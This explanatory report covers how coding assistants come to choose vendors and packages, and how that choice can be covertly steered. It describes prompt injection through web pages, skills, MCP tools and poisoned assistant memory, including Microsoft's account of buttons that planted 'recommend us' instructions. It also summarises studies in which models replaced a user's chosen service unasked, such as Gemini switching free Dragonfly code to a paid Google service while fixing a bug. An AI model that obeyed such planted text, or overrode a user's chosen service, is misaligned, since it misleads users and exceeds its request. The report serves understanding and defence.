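# Covert steering of coding assistants toward particular vendors and packages

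## How a coding assistant comes to choose a package or a vendor

A coding assistant is a language model that writes code. Some only suggest lines for a programmer to accept, while others, known as agents, also run commands, edit files and install software. Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They install packages, which are reusable pieces of software that someone else has published, and rent services from vendors, such as a company that hosts the app or one that delivers its email. People used to choose these packages and vendors themselves, but coding assistants now make many of the choices, often for users who don't name a product or compare alternatives.

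Steering is a deliberate act by someone other than the user that changes an assistant's pick rate for a product, meaning the share of comparable requests in which the assistant chooses it. Steering is covert if nobody discloses it to the affected user. A vendor may steer an assistant to win sales, and an attacker may do it to get malicious code onto the user's machine. Both can try to intervene at several points, and an ordinary request like "add email sending to this app" passes through nearly all of them.

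For that request, the app needs a package that composes messages and hands them over, and usually a vendor whose servers deliver them. The user has specified neither, so the assistant uses its default preference, which is whatever it picks when a request names no product.

### From the request to the installed package

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's agent, Claude Code, gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats, sometimes for dozens of steps. A program around the model, called the harness, supplies tools such as file search, a terminal and web search. It also manages the context window, which is the text in front of the model at each step. This text includes the user's messages, the files and command outputs so far, and standing instructions. The model's choice comes from its weights and its context window, so anyone who wants a different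 choice has to change one of them, or else change what the install command delivers afterwards.

The weights are the numbers inside the model. Training sets them by having the model predict the next fragment of text or code in an enormous collection, and later rounds adjust them toward answers that people or automated graders preferred. If a great many tutorials use one vendor's package to send email, the model becomes likely to suggest that package. The weights also go out of date. *Claude Code's Search Stack*, by Ong, lists the dates Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026: its knowledge was reliable up to May 2025, and its training data ended in August 2025. Its weights therefore don't reflect an email vendor's launch or a doubling of its prices that autumn.

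The maker of a coding assistant puts its own text, the system prompt, into the context window before the user's first message, and the harness can add reminders during the session. Users may notice only the effects. Anthropic gives the example of a line crediting Claude as co-author of a code change, which can appear even though the user never asked for it (a setting removes it). A maker could add a sentence about email vendors in the same way, and few users would ever see it.

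The project itself also influences the choice. If the app already contains an email package, the assistant will probably build on it. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, caution that existing code anchors the agent's recommendations and makes some of them tautological, as when an agent working in a project built on the FastAPI framework recommends FastAPI. Projects also carry instruction files with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which assistants read when a session starts. People usually write these, but software can too. Since version 16.3, the web framework Next.js has added a block of instructions to AGENTS.md when its development server detects a coding agent, and it restores the block if someone deletes it, unless the project switches the feature off. The block is harmless and directs the assistant to documentation that matches the installed version, but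 it shows that a dependency, a package the project relies on, can add instructions that shape the assistant's later work.

The agent may also use retrieval, which means fetching documents or web pages and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Ong writes that Claude Code can do this through Anthropic's own web search, a direct fetch from a known address, search services that the user has added, or a browser. He argues that these routes reward different vendors. A vendor with a clear documentation page can beat a better-known rival if the agent has the address of that page but not of the rival's. After a direct fetch, a second call to the model often condenses the page, so the choice may rest on a summary of what the vendor wrote. A more serious problem is that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions apart from ones that an attacker has embedded in a web page,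 according to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The model may therefore follow instructions in a page about email vendors instead of weighing the page as evidence.

Skills are reusable instruction files that an assistant loads for particular tasks, and rules files work the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code normally keeps a short description of each skill in the context window from the start. When a request matches the description, the full text loads and stays for the rest of the session. A skill can also pre-approve certain tools, so the agent uses them without asking. Resend's *Introducing Email Skills* presents a skill that teaches agents to send email through Resend, and the company says it activates automatically when an agent encounters an email-sending task. In a project with that skill, "add email sending to this app" is close to a request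 for Resend. The person who installed the skill presumably wanted that, but skills can be stored in a project's folder, so a colleague who joins later gets the skill along with the code.

Assistants also receive tool descriptions from MCP servers, which are programs that offer them tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The protocol's documentation calls these tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and calls them itself, based on their names and descriptions. Twilio, which sells messaging services, runs a server with a tool that searches Twilio's interfaces and documentation. An agent that asks that tool a general question about text messages gets a ranked list of answers, all from Twilio. Vendors can package skills and servers together as a plugin. For example, the *Resend* entry in Anthropic's plugin directory offers the email vendor's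 skills and MCP server as one download.

Finally, the agent installs the package. In a JavaScript project it would typically use npm, a package manager whose registry is a large public database of JavaScript software. The install command takes a name, fetches whatever the owner of that name has published, and records it among the project's dependencies. The new package usually brings dependencies of its own. Before version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, packages could also run scripts on the user's machine during installation by default. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) tells developers to approve the scripts they trust, package by package. But the package's ordinary code still runs as soon as the app loads it.

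Whether a person reviews any of this depends on the permission mode. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, now the starting mode for terminal sessions, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Installing a reputable vendor's package is not dangerous, so the classifier will probably allow it without comment, even if the agent's choice was skewed toward that vendor.

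### Bias, promotion and covert steering

Suppose the agent has added a particular vendor's package. There are three quite different stories that could lie behind that line of code.

Provider bias is a systematic preference for certain vendors that the request does not justify. It can arise without anyone intending it, for example from the make-up of the training data. Assistants have a similar unintended problem with versions of a single product. According to the Next.js documentation, they may rely on training data that predates the version in the project, and the interfaces may have changed since. To counter this, the framework's developers ship up-to-date documentation inside the package.

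Open promotion is deliberate, but the user can see it. Anthropic lets the makers of certain command-line programs suggest their own plugins to people using Claude Code. When the agent runs such a program, the program outputs a one-line hint. Claude Code removes the hint before passing the output to the model, and shows the user a dialog headed "Plugin recommendation". If the user doesn't answer within 30 seconds, Claude Code treats that as a no, and it never prompts for the same plugin again.

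Covert steering reverses that by sending the message to the model without the user ever learning of it. In February 2026 Microsoft described real companies, including software companies and a security vendor, that had placed "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opened the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend in future. Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post, forgets about it, and weeks later asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant recommends the provider that planted the instruction, and the finance chief's company signs a contract worth millions. Microsoft observed only attempts, aimed at general chat assistants, and notes that their effect varied by platform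 and over time. Coding assistants also have memories, though. Claude Code, for example, loads the start of its saved notes into every session.

Promotion and covert steering are intentional, unlike a bias, and only promotion is disclosed. Neither the intent nor the disclosure is visible in the finished code. Claude Code usually chooses Resend for email, and Ong and Vikati say they cannot separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training data. A planted instruction to use Resend would leave the same line in the project. Disclosure also may not reach everyone who works on a project. A vendor's skill is open promotion to the developer who installed it, but a colleague who inherits the project may not know the skill was used.

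### Who wants to influence the choice

Assistant makers want people to keep paying for their assistant, which gives them a reason to have it recommend good packages and vendors. Some also sell services that their assistant could recommend, or have partners who do. Assistant makers have the most influence over what the assistant recommends, since they train the model, write the system prompt and run the directories where others list their plugins.

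Vendors want coding assistants to choose their products by default. An email company gains little from one extra installation, but it earns recurring revenue if assistants choose it more often across thousands of new projects. Vendors mostly pursue this in ordinary, public ways, by publishing documentation, example code, skills, and MCP servers.

Some firms now advise vendors on how to influence these choices. Armature states at the top of *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) that it sells growth services to makers of developer tools, and it describes the study as part of its work on "how to influence coding agents choices". Ong's firm, Amplifying, also addresses vendors, and he gives them separate advice for each route: a lasting presence in code and discussions for the model's memory, easily compared pages for web search, and documentation that makes sense from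 a single page for direct fetches. This work is generally called generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or arranging content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. It ranges from tidy documentation to the hidden instructions that Microsoft found, for which free tools were already available.

Malware authors don't need this patience, because they have no product to sell or reputation to protect, and a single installation on the right machine may be enough. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher's warning that agents treat vendor documentation as ground truth, so a wrong name on a trusted page is useful to an attacker.

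| Point of entry | Assistant makers | Vendors | Marketing firms | Malware authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Direct control | Public documentation and example code | Public articles and comparisons | Text or code planted where training may collect it |
| System prompt | Direct control | Only by agreement with the maker | No access | No access without a break-in |
| Existing project | Notes and files the assistant writes | Packages already installed | Through a client's package | Malicious dependencies or contributed files |
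| Fetched pages | Choice of search tool and ranking | Their own sites | Clients' sites and third-party pages | Any page they can publish on or alter |
| Skills and rules files | Bundled skills, plugin directory | Published skills | Skills written for clients | Malicious skills |
| Tool descriptions | Built-in tools | Their own MCP servers | Servers described for clients | Malicious servers |
| Install command | Permission modes and risk checks | Package names they own | Through a client's package | Package names they register or take over |

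### What changes when the assistant acts

Search engines have carried advertising and manipulated rankings for decades, but they give users more chances to notice bias than a coding assistant does. Even when the order of a page of ten results is biased, the page still shows the user that alternatives exist. The user can open a few of them and must then install the chosen one themselves.

A coding agent takes away most of the user's chances to compare products. Armature describes a beginner who wants an app to remember what people type into it and never uses the word "database". The assistant recommends one hosted product with a few reasons, the user accepts, and the agent installs it. The user could not have searched for alternatives, because they didn't know what kind of product they needed. The assistant's reasons are a weak safeguard, because they come from the same model as the recommendation,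 with the same weights and context window. A more experienced developer can object, and Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, but someone must first think the choice is worth discussing. Usually, as Ong and Vikati note, the tool the agent picks is the one that ships.

The choice of a package or vendor can be hard to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can reverse its edits, but not its actions on remote systems. By the time someone reconsiders an email vendor, the project may have an account there, domain records that authorise the vendor to send its mail, and a list of addresses it must no longer email. A malicious package may already have read any passwords and keys it could find.

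The choice also affects later ones, because the package becomes part of the existing code that the assistant reads at the start of its next task. If a user later asks it to "email the customer a receipt", the assistant will most likely use the same vendor, even if whatever influenced the first decision is gone.

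## What assistants choose when nobody is trying to influence them

To show that somebody has steered an assistant, a researcher first needs to know what it picks without steering. Researchers usually give it many ordinary requests that name no product, then count how often each product appears in the code it returns. They have found strong default preferences this way, but have had much less success explaining them.

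The researchers didn't try to steer the assistants, but the results may still reflect earlier steering by others. The researchers couldn't inspect the models' training data, and some of the agents they tested could search the web, which contains many vendors' pages.

### How concentrated the picks are

The most detailed academic test is *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The study combined 30 scenarios in which a program typically needs outside help, such as speech recognition, payments or cloud hosting, with six kinds of coding task to make 17,014 prompts. One kind asks the model to write a program from scratch. The other five (debugging, translating Python into Java, adding tests, adding a feature and removing dead code) start from a program that already uses a particular service. The study uses "provider" for both cloud companies and makers of free packages.

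The seven models all date from 2024: GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125, GPT-4o-2024-08-06, Claude-3.5-Sonnet-20241022, Gemini-1.5-Flash-002, Qwen-Plus-2024-09-19, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama-3.1-405b. They produced 591,083 valid responses, but only the 20,026 that were new programs show what a model picks when it has a free choice.

Zhang and colleagues measured the inequality of the picks with the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. Put the n providers in order from least to most used, and let xᵢ be the number of times the model used the i-th one. Then:

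G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

Suppose a model answers 100 requests and picks five vendors 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 times. The multipliers (2i − n − 1) are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the top of the fraction is −8 − 6 + 0 + 20 + 320 = 326. The bottom is 5 × 100 = 500, which gives an index of 0.652. If the model had picked every vendor 20 times, the index would be 0.

The index never reaches 1, which Zhang and colleagues give as its maximum. When one of n vendors gets every pick, the index equals (n − 1)/n, which is 0.80 with five vendors and 0.95 with twenty. Comparing scenarios with different numbers of vendors is therefore risky. An index of 0.80 means that one vendor gets every pick if there are five, but if there are twenty, it could mean that four share the picks equally and the other sixteen get none.

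The median in the study was 0.80, which indicates strong concentration. Google's services appeared in over 78% of the speech recognition programs and over 89% of the translation programs. For authentication and file storage, no provider's share reached half.

Comparing two models on the same scenario is safer, because the number of providers is then the same. For email marketing, GPT-4o scored 0.85 and Llama-3.1-405b only 0.55, mainly because 80.4% of GPT-4o's programs used SMTP, against 19.7% of Llama's. SMTP is the standard protocol for sending mail, and almost any mail server accepts it, but the study counts it as a provider named "SMTP Inc." Part of the apparent favouritism may therefore be a preference for code that isn't tied to any vendor.

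These models answered single prompts with no project around them. Ong and Vikati ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 inside four small new projects and made 2,430 requests such as "how do i deploy this?" They identified a main pick in 2,073 responses. GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests and releases automatically, accounted for 93.8% of the picks in its category (152 of 162). Stripe accounted for 91.4% of the payment picks (64 of 70), and the models picked Vercel for every JavaScript deployment.

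Some of these counts are small, and Claude Code itself extracted the picks from the responses. When Ong and Vikati checked 50 extractions by hand, about 85% were right. They also have a commercial interest, because their firm, Amplifying (2026), sells vendors a service that measures when coding agents choose their products, along with "playbooks" for doing better. This gives them a reason to want assistants' choices to look important, but no obvious reason to favour Stripe or GitHub.

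Armature's later dataset, also from a firm that sells to vendors, shows the same preference in payments. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) reports that Stripe accounted for nine in ten payment picks across Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Neon, a hosted database, made up 66% of database picks, and Amazon S3 made up 45% of file storage picks.

### Building instead of buying

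In Ong and Vikati's study, Claude Code's most common choice was to write its own code instead of using an existing product, which it did in 252 of 2,073 picks (about 12%). It did this in 69% of picks for feature flags, which turn a feature on for only some users. In the Python project, it built the login system itself every time. Ong and Vikati reviewed 50 of these "custom" answers and judged about 80% to be genuine and the rest ambiguous, so the true rate is probably a little lower.

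Amplifying repeated the test on Claude Fable 5, a newer model, with 810 responses. Custom code rose to 21.4% of picks, from 11% on Sonnet 4.5. When asked to add caching, which stores recent results so that the program doesn't have to fetch them again, Sonnet 4.5 proposed adding a package for Redis, a popular caching tool, while Fable 5 wrote its own cache and explained why. In a third of its custom builds, Fable 5 named a vendor that would later replace the custom code. When it did choose a product, the earlier favourites did even better than before, with GitHub Actions and Stripe both reaching 100%.

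A pick rate can mislead if it leaves out sessions in which the assistant builds its own version instead of choosing a vendor. A vendor could be picked over its rivals every time and still lose business because the assistant has started building its own version. In Armature's data, Claude Code did so in 19% of the applicable sessions, compared with roughly 10% for Codex and Cursor.

### The same request in a different assistant

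Different assistants often favour different products for the same job, which suggests either that no product is plainly the best or that assistants don't reliably find it. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compares Codex running GPT-5.3 with Claude Code running Opus 4.6, using 1,452 picks across five projects and 12 categories. The two agents had the same favourite in seven categories, but in six of those it was custom code. The only named product they agreed on was Grafana, for collecting a program's logs.

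In other areas, the two assistants' choices differed widely. Claude Code chose Twilio for 59% of requests about text messages and notifications, while Codex split its picks between custom code, Twilio and OneSignal. For code that runs on servers close to the user, Codex picked Cloudflare Workers 49% of the time and Claude Code 9%. Some of the sharpest differences involve products that an assistant's own maker had bought, and may reflect vertical integration bias, a model's extra preference for services tied to its maker. Seven out of twelve is not a general rate of agreement, because the study left out payments and automated testing, where the February results suggest agreement would have been more likely.

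Armature tested three agents on a broader range of work. It wrote 1,163 versions of its prompts in the style of four kinds of customer, from beginners who describe a symptom to enterprise engineers who mention compliance. All three agents chose the same vendor in 42% of cases. But when asked to add a voice feature, Claude Code chose Twilio, Codex chose OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor chose Vapi.

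The agents also differ in how often they search the web. Codex searched in 94% of sessions, Cursor in 67% and Claude Code in about 30%, though Claude Code's rate rose towards 80% in fields it knew less well. An agent that searches can respond to current pricing pages. For example, Mailgun, an email vendor, regularly lost to Postmark after agents read that its free plan came with "1-day retention".

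The 42% agreement rate may not hold in everyday use. Armature published 5,292 of the 16,893 sessions it ran, fewer than a third, and its selection may have favoured sessions with a clear winner. It also used one AI model to play the customer and another to validate the sessions and name the winners.

The language of the request also affects what assistants choose. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models the same 60 questions in both English and Chinese. Western tools made up about 96% of the Chinese models' main picks in English, but the answers changed when the questions were in Chinese. A question in Chinese is a fair clue that the app will run in China, where different vendors may be the sensible choice, so the change isn't necessarily a bias.

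### Replacing a service the user had already chosen

An assistant can also replace a service the user has already chosen. Zhang and colleagues began their work after this happened to one of them, who had asked Gemini-1.5-Flash to fix a bug in a speech recognition program. The program was built on Dragonfly, an open-source framework that the team could use for free. Gemini rewrote it to use Google Speech Recognition, which the paper describes as a paid service. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same prompt, fixed the bug.

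The study examined 571,057 responses to the five tasks that start from existing code. The models replaced the user's service in 11,582 of them, an average of 2.00%. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had the highest rate at 3.90%, and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama-3.1-405b had the lowest at 1.40%. Most replacements came from debugging and translation, where the model tends to rewrite a lot of code. Adding tests or features led to a replacement only 0.30% of the time.

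Not all of these replacements are favouritism. The researchers had GPT-4o write the starting programs, five for each service, and nobody checked that they ran. One program called Google's image-analysis service to compress a picture. When asked to remove the dead code, GPT-4o also replaced that service with an ordinary Python imaging package. Zhang and colleagues rightly object that this went beyond the request, but it may also have improved the program.

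The replacements did not closely follow the models' default preferences. The models most often switched to Google, in 14.9% of cases, but they also switched to more than a hundred other providers. They replaced Microsoft most often, in 11.5% of cases. They never replaced Twilio or MongoDB, although each appeared in more than 4,000 cases.

Zhang and colleagues asked 50 people with at least two years of experience in research or software development to judge responses in which a model had replaced one service with another. The participants didn't know about the replacements, and they judged the response acceptable in 87% of their votes. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues describe this as 87% of participants who "cannot directly notice" the change. That is more than the test can support, because someone who noticed the new service and didn't mind it would have cast the same vote as someone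 who missed it.

The researchers then showed everyone the Dragonfly case and explained what Gemini had done. Now 66% thought the change was unnecessary, 60% thought it undermined the user's right to choose, and 46% said it made the experience worse.

Zhang and colleagues also tried seven additions to the prompt that might help. The table averages their results over the seven models.

| Addition to the prompt | Gini index, new programs | Replacement rate, existing programs |
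|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 29.9% |
| Think step by step | 0.87 | 26.8% |
| Treat groups equally and avoid stereotypes | 0.87 | 41.3% |
| Answer quickly | 0.87 | 43.7% |
| Answer from a fair and objective perspective | 0.87 | 43.6% |
| Write five versions using different providers | 0.76 | Not tested |
| Do not change the service | Not tested | 19.9% |
| Use this named service from this named provider | Not tested | 10.0% |

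The replacement rates in this table are only good for comparing one row with another, not for estimating how often replacement happens. The researchers deliberately filled about half of this smaller test with prompts that had triggered a replacement before, so the rates without any addition range from 25.3% to 38.6% depending on the model, compared with an ordinary rate of 2.00%.

Asking the model to be fair and objective did not reduce concentration and was associated with more replacements. Asking for five versions made the picks more varied, but the user then has to choose between five programs. Naming the service worked best, cutting the replacement rate by about 20 percentage points, but that doesn't help beginners who have never heard of any of the vendors.

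### Quality, popularity or fit with the project

A strong preference counts as provider bias only if the request doesn't justify it. An assistant might pick Stripe because Stripe is good, because Stripe appeared very often in its training data, or because Stripe suits the project. Ong and Vikati couldn't separate the first two explanations, but some of the evidence helps narrow down the possibilities.

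Fit clearly matters. Ong and Vikati found that the project made more difference to the pick than random variation between runs did. These are Claude Code's leading choices in three of their projects:

| Need | Next.js web app | Python service | React browser app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Vercel, 100% | Railway, 82% | Vercel, 100% |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 90% | PostgreSQL, 77% | Supabase, 70% |
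| Login | NextAuth.js, 91% | Custom code, 100% | Custom code, 44% |
| Email | Resend, 88% | Custom code, 43% | Resend, 59% |
| File storage | Vercel Blob, 48% | Local files, 65% | AWS S3, 38% |

Vercel makes Next.js, so it is a natural host for a Next.js app. Fit with the project explains less well why Vercel was also picked in every deployment of the React app, since Claude Code often named Netlify as an alternative. Fit also can't explain why Codex and Claude Code choose differently in the same project. At most it narrows the options, and something else in the model determines the choice.

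*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons to doubt that assistants' default choices reflect a judgement of quality. The researchers came from King's College London, the telecoms company BT and GitHub, which sells its own coding assistant. They asked eight models to start five projects in which speed or close control of the hardware matters, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python is usually a poor choice for such work, but it was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model ever used Rust, a fast language designed for this sort of job.

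These choices are harder to defend because they often differ from the models' own recommendations. Twist and colleagues also asked each model to list the best languages for the same projects. Its top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result for providers. A model's stated ranking had a statistically significant positive correlation with its actual use in just 8.1% of cases, though some of the lists are short, which makes significance hard to reach.

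An agent may recommend one product to a buyer and install another for a programmer, so studies that only collect recommendations may not show what agents install. One such study, Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026), covers 161 buying scenarios with seven combinations of model and agent.

Twist and colleagues also found that models overuse familiar packages. Their best-known figure covers only NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. Depending on the model, 35% to 45% of the tasks in which it used NumPy had a reference solution that didn't need it. A reference solution is only one right answer, so some of those uses may have been reasonable.

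The prompt also told the models to use at least one external package. When Twist and colleagues reran the test on two of the models without that instruction, the same few packages still dominated. They also remark that each model used only 32 to 39 different packages, but this is less striking given that the reference solutions used just 34.

The eight models studied by Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are now old. The study appeared in a conference volume in July 2026, but its newest models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024. The models strongly favoured established packages. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, released in 2018, even though FastAPI was gaining users faster.

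Popularity in the training data probably explains that pattern, but a simple count of mentions is a poor predictor of what the newer agents choose. In Ong and Vikati's study, Claude Code mentioned Redux, a long-established package for managing an app's state, 23 times and never made it the main pick. Armature's agents brought up PayPal in 139 sessions and chose it in none, and they brought up LangChain, a toolkit for building AI apps, 194 times and chose it 4 times. Enterprise DNA, summarizing the same dataset, adds that Supabase reportedly has three times as many mentions in training data as Neon, yet the agents chose Neon far more often. Outsiders can't count those mentions, so the ratio is only an estimate.

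Recent training data may influence a model's choices more than older data. In the Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 used Prisma, a package for working with databases, in 79% of its picks, while Opus 4.6 chose the newer Drizzle every time. Each model made only about fifteen picks, but Fable 5 showed the same pattern in Amplifying's rerun, preferring Drizzle by 13 to 1. The date of the training data is the most likely cause, but this isn't proven, because the models also differ in size and later training.

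The models' choices also don't consistently match popularity among paying customers. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 report that gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. In the cloud-hosting programs that their seven models wrote, Amazon's share was over 30%, roughly in line with the market, but Azure's was only 2%. The prompts asked for "open-source services", but neither company's cloud is open source, so the wording is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

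A more likely reason is that the training data doesn't represent the whole market. The study tested mostly Python, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, many of Microsoft's customers write in other languages, such as C#. Companies also keep much of their code private. If this explanation is right, Azure's 2% reflects an unintended provider bias, but Microsoft still loses business. Amplifying similarly says that "documentation gravity" may explain the gaps between Codex and Claude Code without any deliberate steering.

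Assistants may also write better code for popular tools, in which case choosing those tools helps the user. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,011 programming puzzles, nine languages and five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% of the puzzles at the first attempt in Python, but 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket, two much less common languages.

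They found the same when Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 built whole applications inside Cursor, CodeBuddy and Copilot. The assistant typically needed one or two rounds of correction with mainstream tools, and often five to ten with niche ones. The prompts named the tools, so this tests how well assistants work with each tool and gives little evidence of which they would choose.

The "Matthew effect" in the title is the idea that the rich get richer. If assistants work best with popular tools, more people will use those tools and publish code with them, and the next models will learn from that code and work even better with those tools. Each step is plausible, but Gu and colleagues measured only the first, and they leave open how much assistants add to the advantage popular tools already had. The Claude Code results don't fit this idea well. Redux and Prisma were both popular and had years of public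 code, yet Claude Code dropped Prisma between one model and the next.

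## Assistants whose makers own, favour or advertise the services chosen

Google trains the Gemini models and also sells cloud services, so it earns money when Gemini writes code that uses Google Cloud. Amazon, IBM and Alibaba are in the same position with their own models. If Gemini often picks Google's services, that alone is weak evidence of bias toward its maker, because other companies' models often pick them too. A better test compares Gemini with models whose makers have no stake in any of the big cloud providers.

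Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, made that comparison with VIBench, a benchmark for vertical integration bias.

### How VIBench measures the bias

VIBench has 20 scenarios in which a Python program needs an outside service, such as speech recognition, file storage or messaging between programs. In each scenario, several companies offer comparable services. Catal and colleagues split every scenario into four small tasks and worded each task in three ways: as a plain request, as code with gaps to fill in, and as a request with a list of suitable services from different companies. They gave each of the 240 prompts to 13 models five times and collected 15,600 answers.

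Ten of the models are affiliated, two each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. The other three, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and xAI's Grok-4.1 Fast, are controls whose makers have no known tie to those companies' services. OpenAI's affiliation is looser than the rest. Catal and colleagues pair it with Microsoft, its main cloud partner at the time, and in 17 of the 20 scenarios the service counted as OpenAI's own is Microsoft's. They tested no Claude models, so their results don't show whether Claude favours Anthropic or its partners.

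A model's score is its pick rate for its own company minus the controls' pick rate for that same company, averaged over the scenarios:

VIB = Σ wₛ (pₛ − cₛ)

Here pₛ is the affiliated model's rate in scenario s, cₛ is the controls' rate, and wₛ is the share of the model's answers that came from that scenario. If a program uses services from two companies, each company gets half a pick. Take a Google model with equal numbers of answers in two scenarios:

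- Messaging: the model picks Google 60% of the time and the controls 35%, a difference of +25 points.
- File storage: the model picks Google 20% of the time and the controls 25%, a difference of −5 points.

Its score is the average of the two, +10 points. Subtracting the controls' rate removes the effect of anything that leads models in general to choose Google, such as its size or the amount of public code that uses it.

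### Stronger in agents than in single answers

Catal and colleagues also ran an agent version of the test, in which seven of the affiliated models and the three controls each built small projects of ten files, with 2,000 runs in total. Four of the files match the four tasks in the single-answer test, so the two sets of scores can be compared. The scores below are in percentage points.

| Model | Own company | Single answers | Agent runs |
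|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
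| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |

In single answers, six of the ten models favoured their own company by a statistically significant margin, and each of the five companies had at least one such model. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its answers, while the controls averaged 28.2%.

Two models leaned significantly away from their makers' services. One of them, Amazon's Nova-2 Lite, used Amazon in only 11.8% of its answers and Google in 44.7%. A company trying to make its models promote its cloud would be unlikely to release both Nova Pro and Nova-2 Lite, so the differences between models look more like unintended results of training than a policy.

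The scores also depend on which models serve as controls, and the three used here differ. Grok used Google in 18.9% of single answers, and Mistral's model did so in 33.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would score +28.1 against Grok alone and +13.3 against Mistral's model alone, so it favours Google either way. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would change from −4.5 to +4.9 against Grok alone. The study's confidence intervals allow for chance differences between prompts, but not for the choice of controls.

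All seven models tested as agents had significantly positive scores, and most scores were well above those for single answers. Google's and Amazon's models scored higher because they used their makers' services more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash's use of Google services rose from 47.0% to 71.4%, and Nova Pro's use of Amazon services rose from 37.9% to 53.1%. GPT-5.4's use of Microsoft and OpenAI services fell slightly, from 27.7% to 26.8%, and its score rose only because the controls' use of them fell much further, from 27.2% to 19.9%. Its higher score is therefore weak evidence that working as an agent made GPT-5.4 favour its maker's partner more.

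Catal and colleagues ran the agents in OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with any company's models, and then repeated the test in a harness from OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored +37.2 and Nova Pro +22.9. The small effects for IBM and Alibaba nearly disappeared, at +0.2 and −0.9, so they are probably best ignored.

It is unclear why agents are more biased. Repeating the first choice in every file wouldn't explain it, because that would make the files agree with each other without making Google more common on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already using Google in about three-quarters of its first files. The agents' instructions also required a concrete outside provider in every scored file, so VIBench measures which company an agent favours when it has to pick one, but not how often it would pick one if it didn't have to. When given the choice, Claude Code often writes its own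 code instead of using a vendor.

### How one choice leads to others

The last four files in each project do jobs that don't depend on the first. In the messaging scenario, for example, they summarize the results, check messages for unsafe content, translate them and store a record of them. A program can send its messages through Google and translate them with Amazon.

Catal and colleagues measured persistence only in runs where the first file used the model's own company. They calculated the share of the last four files that went to the same company, again splitting the credit when a file used several. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first file used Google in 149 of the 197 runs where they could identify a choice, and persistence in those runs was 90.3%. It was 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 51.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 77.8%, but from only nine runs, with a confidence interval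 of 44% to 100%.

The 90.3% has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the first choice affected the later ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses Google so often that it would probably have used Google in most of the later files anyway. Measuring the effect of the first choice would require comparing these runs with runs of the same scenario that started with another company.

It can be reasonable for an assistant to stick with one company, as plenty of programmers would, because the developer then has one account, one bill and one set of access keys. But a biased first choice then leads to several more services from the same company, and the developer has more to replace if they later want to leave.

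### Why listing the alternatives didn't reliably help

One might expect a model to choose more evenly if it has the alternatives in front of it. In the prompts with a list, Catal and colleagues named suitable services from several companies, stated that the order was arbitrary, and allowed the model to use something else. These are the scores for the four models with the largest effects in agent runs:

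| Model | Single answers, plain request | Single answers, with list | Agent runs, plain request | Agent runs, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +30.9 | −3.5 | +39.3 | +39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.7 | −10.7 | +13.1 | +19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +1.0 | +9.1 | +22.8 | +13.5 |
| Nova Pro | +4.9 | +16.8 | +51.0 | +10.6 |

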